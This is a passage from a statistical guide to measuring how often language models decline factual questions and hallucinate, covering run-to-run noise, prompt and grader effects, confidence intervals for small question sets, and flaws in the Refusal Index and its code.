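Wang found that answer noise is usually larger than question noise when two models are compared on the same questions. Pairing the models' results by question cancels much of the question noise but none of the answer noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. Like Wang's other findings, this may not hold for abstention.

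The split also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's responses are. On CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, Wang found mostly question noise at a temperature of 0.2 and mostly answer noise at 0.8, but the total noise was about the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so can change the score itself. For example, a model with a 40% chance of declining each question would have an abstention rate of about 40%, but at a temperature of 0, where it always gives its most likely response, it might not decline any.

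Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of answer noise. For a yes-or-no result, the answer variance is half the share of questions on which the two runs disagree. Suppose a model declines 13% of 1,000 questions and its decision differs between runs on 10% of the 1,000. The answer variance is then 0.05 out of a total variance of 0.113. Averaging the two runs would lower the standard error of the abstention rate from 1.06 to 0.94 percentage points, and unlimited runs would lower it to 0.79.

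Repeat runs should be compared question by question. Some evaluations instead estimate answer noise from how much the overall score changes from run to run. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on question-level results. The run-to-run spread also leaves out question noise.

### How repeatable individual abstentions are

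Nobody appears to have published how often models repeat their abstentions on factual questions. The two closest studies of abstention cover social bias and safety.

Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, tested small models on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. These questions don't contain enough information to pick a person, so the correct choice is the "unknown" option. Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.3. Rath split the five runs into groups of two and three and correlated the questions' abstention rates between the two groups. The correlations, averaged over all ten possible splits, ranged from 0.37 to 0.99.

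| Model | Abstention rate | Questions declined at least once in five runs | Correlation between groups of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 83% | 84% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 77% | 0.99 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 10% | 0.74 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 32% | 59% | 0.65 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 19% | 44% | 0.53 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 32% | 73% | 0.37 |

Gemma 2 2B declined nearly the same questions in every run. SmolLM2-360M declined about a third of the questions in a typical run, but nearly three quarters of them at least once. SmolLM2-135M had the same abstention rate as SmolLM2-360M but was much more consistent, so the rate doesn't measure consistency between runs.

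In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) studied refusals of harmful requests. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 requests 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the most common label for that request 92.5% of the time. Within a single temperature, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

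These percentages overstate how well a single response predicts the most common label. About 83% of Llama's responses were refusals, so predicting a refusal every time would also have matched most of the labels. The single response was also one of the responses used to determine the most common label, which made a match more likely.

Most of the inconsistency was in unclear cases. Llama was unstable on 89% of the copyright-related requests, meaning that fewer than 16 of its 20 responses to each had the same label, but on none of the 15 requests about self-harm. If factual questions work the same way, a model would abstain least consistently on questions whose answers it has only partly learned.

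Neither study tests factual questions. The closest evidence on those comes from *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, by Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford (2026). They asked models 200 questions from AA-Omniscience five times each. For three models accessed through an API, the interface for software developers, two runs agreed on whether the answer was correct 84.6%, 90.2% and 92.7% of the time.

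Halving the disagreement gives answer variances of about 0.04 to 0.08. If a model gets 40% of the questions right, the total variance is 0.24, so answer noise makes up 15% to 32% of it. Even unlimited repeat runs would reduce the standard error of the correct-answer rate by only 8% to 18%.

The gain is larger when comparing two models, because both contribute answer noise. By the rule of thumb from Wang's larger study, the variance of their differences would also be about 0.24. Answer noise would make up 30% to 64% of that variance, which is more than question noise for the least consistent of these models but less for the most consistent.

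Abstentions could be less repeatable than these figures suggest. The Stanford team recorded only whether each answer was correct, so a model that declined a question in one run and answered it wrongly in the next would count as consistent. Pan and colleagues collected 100 responses per question, which would show how repeatable factual abstentions are, but they report only the AUROC.

### Why single runs can lower the Refusal Index

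The Refusal Index concerns probabilities, but the two-pass method of Pan and colleagues assumes a fixed threshold between the questions a model always declines and those it always answers. In reality, a model with a 60% chance of declining a question will answer it in about four runs out of ten.

This can make the estimate much too low. Suppose the model is as likely to decline each question as to get it wrong, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 across the questions. Of any two questions, the model is more likely to decline the one it is more likely to get wrong, so the index as defined is 1.

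Now suppose the two results for each question are independent draws. Half the questions are declined and half are wrong, so 25% would be both if there were no link. The actual share is the average of the squared chances, which is 0.5² + 0.4²/12, or 26.3%. The two-pass calculation converts this small excess into an index of only 0.08. A larger benchmark would only make that estimate more precise.

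The size of the problem depends on how consistent the model is. In every row of the next table, the average chance is 50% and the index as defined is 1.

| Chances of being declined and of being wrong | Questions where each result changes between two runs | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|
| All exactly 0 or 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Mostly near 0 or 1 | 15% | 0.88 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 33% | 0.48 |
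| Spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 | 39% | 0.32 |
| Spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 | 47% | 0.08 |

The last row is an extreme case. On AA-Omniscience, correctness changed between runs on only about 7% to 15% of questions. The loss would be small if abstentions are equally repeatable, but it could be large if they are more like those of SmolLM2-360M. Two models with the same true link could also get different scores because one is more consistent.

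The draws may not be independent, either. A model might decline in the runs where it fails to recall the answer and answer correctly in the others. Its single-run index would then be higher than the table suggests.

The index's correlation of 0.85 with the AUROC from 100 responses per question is good evidence that single runs preserve much of the ranking. It is weaker evidence about whether the index is too low, because the correlation would hardly change if inconsistency lowered every model's index by a similar proportion. Inconsistent answers also lower the AUROC, because it uses only one correctness label per question. In the example with an index of 0.08, the AUROC would be about 0.63 instead of 1, even if the 100 responses perfectly measured the chance of declining.

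Anyone reporting the index can check for this problem by running both passes a second time and counting how many results change. If few do, single runs are probably adequate.

### Prompt wording

Changing the prompt can shift an abstention rate far more than sampling error does. Pan and colleagues tested four prompts on five models. The prompts differed in their instructions and in how many of their ten worked examples showed the model declining to answer, which ranged from zero to six. The table gives the coefficient of variation across the four prompts, averaged over the models.

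| Score | Coefficient of variation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 0.39 |
| Correct-answer rate | 0.31 |
| F-score | 0.22 |
| Accuracy when answering | 0.19 |
| Refusal Index | 0.09 |

For a model that declines 40% of questions on average, a coefficient of 0.39 means the abstention rate typically moves by about 16 points between prompts. The standard error on 1,000 questions would be 1.5 points. Pan and colleagues designed the prompts to change how often models decline, so ordinary differences in wording would probably change the rate less.

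The prompts mostly affected whether the models answered, rather than whether their answers were correct. When a model answered the same question under two prompts, the two answers got the same grade more than 90% of the time.

The index's sensitivity to prompts may be even lower than 0.09. The coefficients for Mistral-123B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B were 0.04, 0.03 and 0.07. Pan and colleagues' confidence intervals for these models imply sampling errors of about 0.05, 0.04 and 0.09 on the same scale, so much of the variation could be noise. Gemma 3 12B is an exception, with a coefficient of 0.23.

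The same wording can also affect models differently. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how models respond to a hint about the answer when the evidence is neutral. When a user insisted on a claim, the abstention rate rose by 41 points for gpt-oss and 21 points for Qwen3.5, but barely changed for Gemma. When the claim appeared as a confident earlier reply from the assistant, the rate fell by 32 points for Gemma and 7 points for gpt-oss. A ranking of these models by abstention rate could therefore depend on the prompt.

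Simply offering a way to decline can also affect the abstention score. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models chose "Unknown" on some questions but got about 66% of them right once that option was removed. Guessing would have given at most 50%. A model that knew the answers to about a third of the questions and guessed the rest with 50% accuracy would also get about 66% right, so the paper's conclusion that the models could answer these questions but chose not to is true of only some of them.

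The same prompt can produce different results in a chatbot than through an API, partly because chatbots add hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues found that models' accuracy across nine benchmarks was 3.4 points higher on average through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions to the API prompts didn't reliably close the gap. They didn't report abstention separately, but an abstention rate measured through an API may also differ from the rate chatbot users see.

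If the goal is to describe a model's behavior across many reasonable prompts, the prompts are a sample too, and the variance they add to the score shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. Testing four prompts on 500 questions each is then usually more informative than testing one prompt on 2,000. To predict behavior in one product, it makes more sense to use that product's prompt.

### Misread abstentions

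Some of the apparent effect of wording may come from grading. In the search-agent study, the insistent user asked the model to confirm a claim. If the model replied that it could not confirm the claim, that counted as an abstention, even though it may have been a reasonable response.

A grader can miss real abstentions, and it can also mistake answers for abstentions. If the true abstention rate is *r*, the grader catches a share *s* of the abstentions, and it misreads a share *f* of the answers, the measured rate is

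*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*

Suppose a model declines 5% of questions, and the grader correctly identifies 95% of abstentions but marks 2% of answers as abstentions. The measured abstention rate is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.65%. The 2% error affects the rate more than the missed abstentions do because there are 19 times as many answers as abstentions.

The bias is 1.65 points, about the same as the standard error on 175 questions. On any larger benchmark, the bias is larger than the standard error. With 3,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5.8% to 7.5% and exclude the true rate of 5%.

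With the same grader, the bias is zero when the true abstention rate is about 29%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. Above that, the measured rate is too low. The measured difference between two models is 93% of the true difference, so comparisons are less distorted than individual scores. This holds only if the grader is equally accurate for both models. A grader that often mistakes hedged answers for abstentions will overstate the abstention rate of a model that hedges a lot.

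Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction:

*r* = (measured rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.0665 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02), which is 5% again.

The correction needs good estimates of *s* and *f*, which come from checking some of the grader's decisions by hand. If people check 200 answers and find that the grader misread four, the estimate of *f* is 2% with a standard error of about 1 point. The corrected abstention rate then has at least that much error, however many questions the benchmark has. To make this error as small as the sampling error on 3,000 questions, people would have to check about 850 answers. When a model rarely declines, checking its answers is much more useful than checking its abstentions, because an error in *s* hardly affects the result.

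Grading errors also affect the Refusal Index. In the earlier example, a model declined 100 of 1,000 questions and had an index of 0.25. The same grader would count about 18 of its answers as abstentions and five of its abstentions as wrong answers, which would lower the index to about 0.21. This bias is smaller than the standard error with 1,000 questions but exceeds it with more than about 2,500.

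### How accurate graders are

Published error rates vary widely, partly because studies define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to detect abstentions, and the model matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The paper's definition of abstention includes caveats and partial answers, which are harder to classify than a plain "I don't know".

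The correction needs separate values for *s* and *f*, which a single accuracy figure doesn't give, but the figure does show how large the error could be. If the grader were wrong 12% of the time on both abstentions and answers, a true abstention rate of 5% would appear as 15.8%.

Wang and colleagues report that their graders did much better, agreeing with human reviewers on 98.7% of 1,280 items. But most of their benchmarks are multiple choice or have numeric answers, and the reviewers mainly checked correctness.

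The choice of grader can also change the result. In Larsen's study, two judge models labeled the same 35,005 responses and agreed on 89.1% of them. One counted 87% of the responses as refusals and the other 80%, a gap of nearly 7 points due entirely to the judges. One judge also gave different labels to 0.4% of pairs of identical responses for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Simple grading rules can be worse than a judge model. Rath examined a fallback rule, common in multiple-choice tests, that takes the first A, B or C anywhere in a response as the answer. For the models most affected, up to 91% of the answers it extracted would have been unreliable, and almost all of them would have been A.

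A fixed format makes abstentions easier to detect. Pan and colleagues told models to decline by writing a specific word in a marked answer field, which a program can find without judgment. A judge model graded the remaining responses and identified abstentions that didn't follow the format. Vague replies still required judgment. Under the grading rules, a reply that lacks the essential information but doesn't contradict the correct answer counts as an abstention, even if the model attempted an answer.

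## Getting usable results from a small question set

With about 100 questions, sampling error usually matters more than grading errors, and the usual formula tends to understate the sampling error. A set this size can still give a rough abstention rate and a much rougher hallucination rate, but it is almost useless for measuring the link between declining and being wrong.

### Small sets in use

Anthropic tests its Claude models on 100Q-Hard, "an internal set of hard, human-authored questions" (*System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, 2026). The name suggests there are 100 questions. Opus 4.8 had a lower net score than Opus 4.7 on 100Q-Hard and on SimpleQA Verified, Google's variant of SimpleQA, but a higher one on AA-Omniscience and on ECLeKTic, a benchmark in twelve languages. None of the four differences was statistically significant.

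Suppose two models each get about 60 of the 100 questions in 100Q-Hard right and 27 wrong in a single run. If their errors are independent, their net scores would have to differ by about 35 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pairing the results by question would lower that threshold, but probably not to the typical gap between successive versions of a model.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported another close result on closed-book factual questions. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars.

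AA-Omniscience also contains small sets. One is the 600 questions that Jackson and colleagues published, which have the same mix of topics as the full set. The questions on any single topic form another.

The table shows 95% margins from the usual formula, for a model that gets 60% of questions right and 27% wrong and declines 13%.

| Question set | Questions | Margin for the abstention rate | Margin for the hallucination rate |
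|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, public questions | 600 | 2.7 points | 5.9 points |
| AA-Omniscience, one topic in the original | 143 | 5.5 points | 12.1 points |
| 100Q-Hard, if it has 100 questions | 100 | 6.6 points | 14.5 points |
| AA-Omniscience, one topic in v1.1 | 71 | 7.8 points | 17.2 points |

### Why the usual interval fails

These margins can be too narrow, especially for a model that rarely declines to answer. The standard error in the usual interval is calculated from the observed rate, so a sample with unusually few abstentions also produces an unusually small standard error.

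Suppose a model declines 3% of questions in the long run but only one in a particular set of 100. The observed rate is 1% with a standard error of 1 point, so the 95% interval ends just below 3%. If the model declines none of the 100, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. One of these two results occurs in about one set in five, so the "95%" interval contains this model's true rate only about 80% of the time.

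Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often this kind of failure occurs. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval when there are many questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy.

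With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, averaged over all accuracies. The interval does worse than that average near 0% and 100%, where many abstention rates lie. Bootstrapping also fell short, because it can only resample the observed results. If a model declined no questions, every resample contains no abstentions.

The problem also appears with real models. When Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals for a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some extended outside the 0% to 100% range and others had zero width.

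### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by using a different standard error for each possible true rate. It includes every rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed result. A true rate of 3% has a standard error of 1.7 points on 100 questions, so the interval for an observed rate of 1% includes it. For the model that declines 3% of questions, a Wilson interval contains the true rate about 97% of the time.

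If a model declines *x* of *n* questions, and *p* is *x*/*n*, the 95% Wilson interval is

(*x* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96 √(*np*(1 − *p*) + 0.96)/(*n* + 3.84)

The interval's center is roughly the abstention rate we would get after adding two declined questions and two answered ones. This moves the center slightly toward 50% and keeps the interval between 0% and 100%.

A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which abstention rates are plausible before seeing any results. The simplest assumption is that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *x* abstentions in *n* questions, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *x* and 1 + *n* − *x*, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

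We can apply both methods to the model in the table. Out of 100 questions, it gets 60 right, gets 27 wrong and declines 13. Its hallucination rate is 27 out of the 40 questions it does not answer correctly.

| Score | Observed | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 13% | 6.4% to 19.6% | 7.8% to 21.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 67.5% | 53% to 82% | 52% to 80% |

The Bayesian intervals are nearly the same as the Wilson ones. By either method, the hallucination rate could be anywhere from about half to four fifths, while the abstention rate is known to within about 8 points.

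The Wilson formula works only for shares, but the Bayesian method also works for the net score and the F-score. We draw thousands of plausible combinations of the three rates from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. We calculate the score for each combination and use the middle 95% of those scores as the interval. Here, the net score is 33 and the interval runs from about 15 to 48.

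In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both methods had close to the right coverage even on the smallest question sets. The main test somewhat favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide on small sets, which is safer than being too narrow.

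Neither interval allows for related questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for small sets with several questions per source, the usual correction for grouping also gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size.

### When a model never declines

If a model declines none of 100 questions, its true abstention rate may still be about 3%. A model with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of declining none of them. In general, zero abstentions in *n* questions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. The Wilson interval is slightly wider, extending to 3.7% for 100 questions.

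The same rule applies to scores that use only some of the questions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and declines the other 40, its observed hallucination rate is 0%, but the true rate could be about 7%.

When a benchmark asks each question more than once, the effective sample size *n* is between the number of questions and the number of responses. In the Arctic benchmark by Wilcox and colleagues, one model was asked 194 questions three times each and never declined to answer. The upper limit on its abstention rate is about 1.5% if the model behaves the same way in every run, and about 0.5% if the runs are independent.

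### Comparing two models on 100 questions

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same questions. On small sets, the usual paired interval contained the true difference much less often than it should have.

The exact version of McNemar's test compares two models' abstention rates without relying on a normal approximation. It takes the questions on which only one model abstains and calculates how often fair coin flips would split them at least as unevenly between the models. Suppose there are 13 such questions out of 100. If they split 10 to 3, the abstention rates differ by 7 points, but the p-value is 0.09. A significant result would require a split of at least 11 to 2, or a difference of 9 points.

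A Bayesian analysis can also estimate the probability that one model declines more often than another. If one model declines 13 of 100 questions and another declines 20, and we ignore the pairing, there is about a 90% probability that the second has the higher true rate. That may be enough to choose between two otherwise similar models, but it is weak evidence for a published ranking.

### The Refusal Index on 100 questions

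The model in the earlier Refusal Index example declined 100 of 1,000 questions, and 30 of those abstentions were false. On 100 questions, we would expect 10 abstentions, 3 of them false. The index would still be 0.25, but its margin of error would be about ±0.39. The resulting interval, −0.14 to 0.64, includes every index that Pan and colleagues report for 16 models on SimpleQA.

A single forced answer can move the index by more than 0.1. The next table is for a model that declines 10 questions and answers the other 90, half of them correctly. The last column gives the chance of each result if the model's true share of false abstentions is 30%.

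| False abstentions among 10 declined questions | Refusal Index | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 10% |
| 6 or more | below 0 | 5% |

The same model could therefore appear to have perfect judgment or none. The margin of 0.39 is itself unreliable with so few false abstentions. This model would need about 330 questions to reach Brown and Benedetti's minimum of 10, and the margin would still be about 0.21.

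The index can't be calculated when a model declines nothing, and Pan and colleagues' code then returns 0. The code also returns 0 when a model declines everything. In both cases, the 0 looks like a lack of skill, but there is too little information to measure skill.

A model that rarely abstains is likely to decline no questions on a small set. If it declines 3% of questions overall, it has about a 5% chance of declining none out of 100. The public AA-Omniscience questions average about 14 per topic, which raises that chance to 65%. Averaging the index over topics would mix many meaningless zeros with the real estimates and make the model look worse than it is. Returning a missing value instead of zero would be better.

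The code has another problem, which can affect question sets of any size. Pan and colleagues describe its first input as accuracy on attempted questions, but the code divides that input by the share of questions attempted, so the input has to be the correct-answer rate. In the example, entering accuracy on attempted questions instead would raise the index from 0.25 to above 0.9.

### Repeat runs

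If new questions are expensive, the easiest remedy is to run the existing ones again, but this reduces only answer noise. In the earlier example, a model declined 13% of questions, and its decision differed between two runs on 10%. Running 100 such questions ten times would take 1,000 responses and measure the model's abstention rate about as precisely as running 166 questions once.

Treating the 1,000 responses as independent would give a Wilson interval of 11% to 15%. The correct interval is about 8% to 18%.

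### Pooling several sets

Combining a small set with others adds questions but changes what the score measures. If a model declines to answer 5% of the questions in one set and 45% in another, the pooled rate depends mostly on how many questions each set has. Reporting each rate separately, or averaging them with weights chosen in advance, is clearer.

Bowyer and colleagues also object to pooling because questions from different sub-tasks aren't a single random sample, so the usual interval isn't justified for the pooled total. They recommend treating each sub-task separately, which leaves small samples again.

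Pooling is especially risky when measuring the link between declining and being wrong. Suppose a model declines 5% of an easy set and would get 20% of the questions wrong if it had to answer them all. On a hard set of the same size, it declines 45% and would get 80% wrong. Within each set, it declines questions at random, so the index is 0 for each set, but it is about 0.45 when the sets are pooled.

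That result does show that the model declines more of the harder set, but not that it can tell which questions within a set it would get wrong. Calculating the link within each set and averaging the results avoids confusing the two, although each estimate is then based on few abstentions.

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets of unanswerable or underspecified questions. Kirichenko and colleagues released summary scores for each model instead of a label for each response, so other researchers can't use the published results to run a paired comparison or pool the responses differently.

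### Adding questions near the limit of what models know

Harder questions make more of a small set usable for measuring the hallucination rate, which is calculated only from questions the model doesn't answer correctly. If the share of correct answers fell from 60% to 30%, a 100-question set would have 70 usable questions instead of 40. If the hallucination rate stayed the same, its standard error would fall from 7.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

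The Refusal Index can benefit too, since raising the abstention rate from 10% to 50% can nearly halve the number of questions it needs.

If a benchmark keeps only harder questions, its results describe only those questions. Choosing questions by how one of the tested models performed can also make the comparison unfair. Suppose two models each answer half the questions in a large pool correctly, and whether one gets a question right is unrelated to whether the other does. If the benchmark keeps only the questions the first model got wrong, the first model will score 0% and the second 50%, although they did equally well on the full pool.

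Choosing questions that a model declined in a pilot causes a similar problem. If it has a 50% chance of declining each of 200 questions, it will decline about 100 of them in the pilot. In a second run of those 100, it will decline only about 50, so the abstention rate appears to have halved even though the model hasn't changed.

Both problems are smaller if designers judge difficulty from models they won't test. They can also correct for selecting extra hard questions if they know what share of the full pool is hard. Suppose half the pool is hard, and the model declines 24% of the hard questions and 2% of the easy ones. Testing 80 hard questions and 20 easy ones, then weighting the two rates equally, gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate of 13%. The standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for 100 questions drawn at random. A random sample would need about 39 more questions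 to be as precise, but this method requires a large pool already sorted by difficulty.

### Dropping topic breakdowns

Leaving out per-topic results requires no extra runs and removes many of the least reliable numbers. With 14 questions per topic, a model with a true abstention rate of 13% in every topic would show no abstentions in about 6 of the 42 topics. In a topic where it declines 2 of 14 questions, the 95% Wilson interval for its abstention rate runs from 4% to 40%.

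An overall score can hide a real weakness in one area. A hospital that cares much more about health questions than about the overall score would do better to ask only health questions than to spread the same number over 42 topics. Reporting a score for each of the benchmark's six domains is a compromise between one overall score and 42 topic scores, since the public set averages 100 questions per domain.

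### Reporting counts instead of a correlation

For the 100-question example, a report could simply give the counts. The model declined 10 questions and, when forced to answer them, got 3 right and 7 wrong. It chose to answer the other 90 and got 45 right, or 50%. The false-abstention share is 30%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. That range includes 50%, so there is no clear evidence of a link between declining a question and getting it wrong.

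These counts are all the data the Refusal Index uses, and reporting them doesn't require its assumption about normally distributed hidden scores. Another researcher can combine them with counts from a new set of similar questions, or calculate the index or another measure based on them. Counts are less convenient for a leaderboard because they don't give a single number for ranking models, but with 100 questions, a ranking by the index would mostly reflect chance.

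### What to report

A report on a small question set should include:

- the number of questions, how the designers chose them and which ones share a source
- the number of runs per question, the prompt and the temperature
- the numbers of correct, wrong and declined questions, with partly correct answers listed separately if the grader uses that category
- a Wilson or Bayesian interval for each rate, with the number of questions it is based on
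- the numbers of right and wrong forced answers, including how often the model declined again
- for two models, how many questions only the first declined and how many only the second declined
- the grader's error rates on abstentions and on answers, with the number of responses that people checked
- the Refusal Index only if each of its four groups has at least 10 questions, and "not estimable" if the model declined nothing or everything
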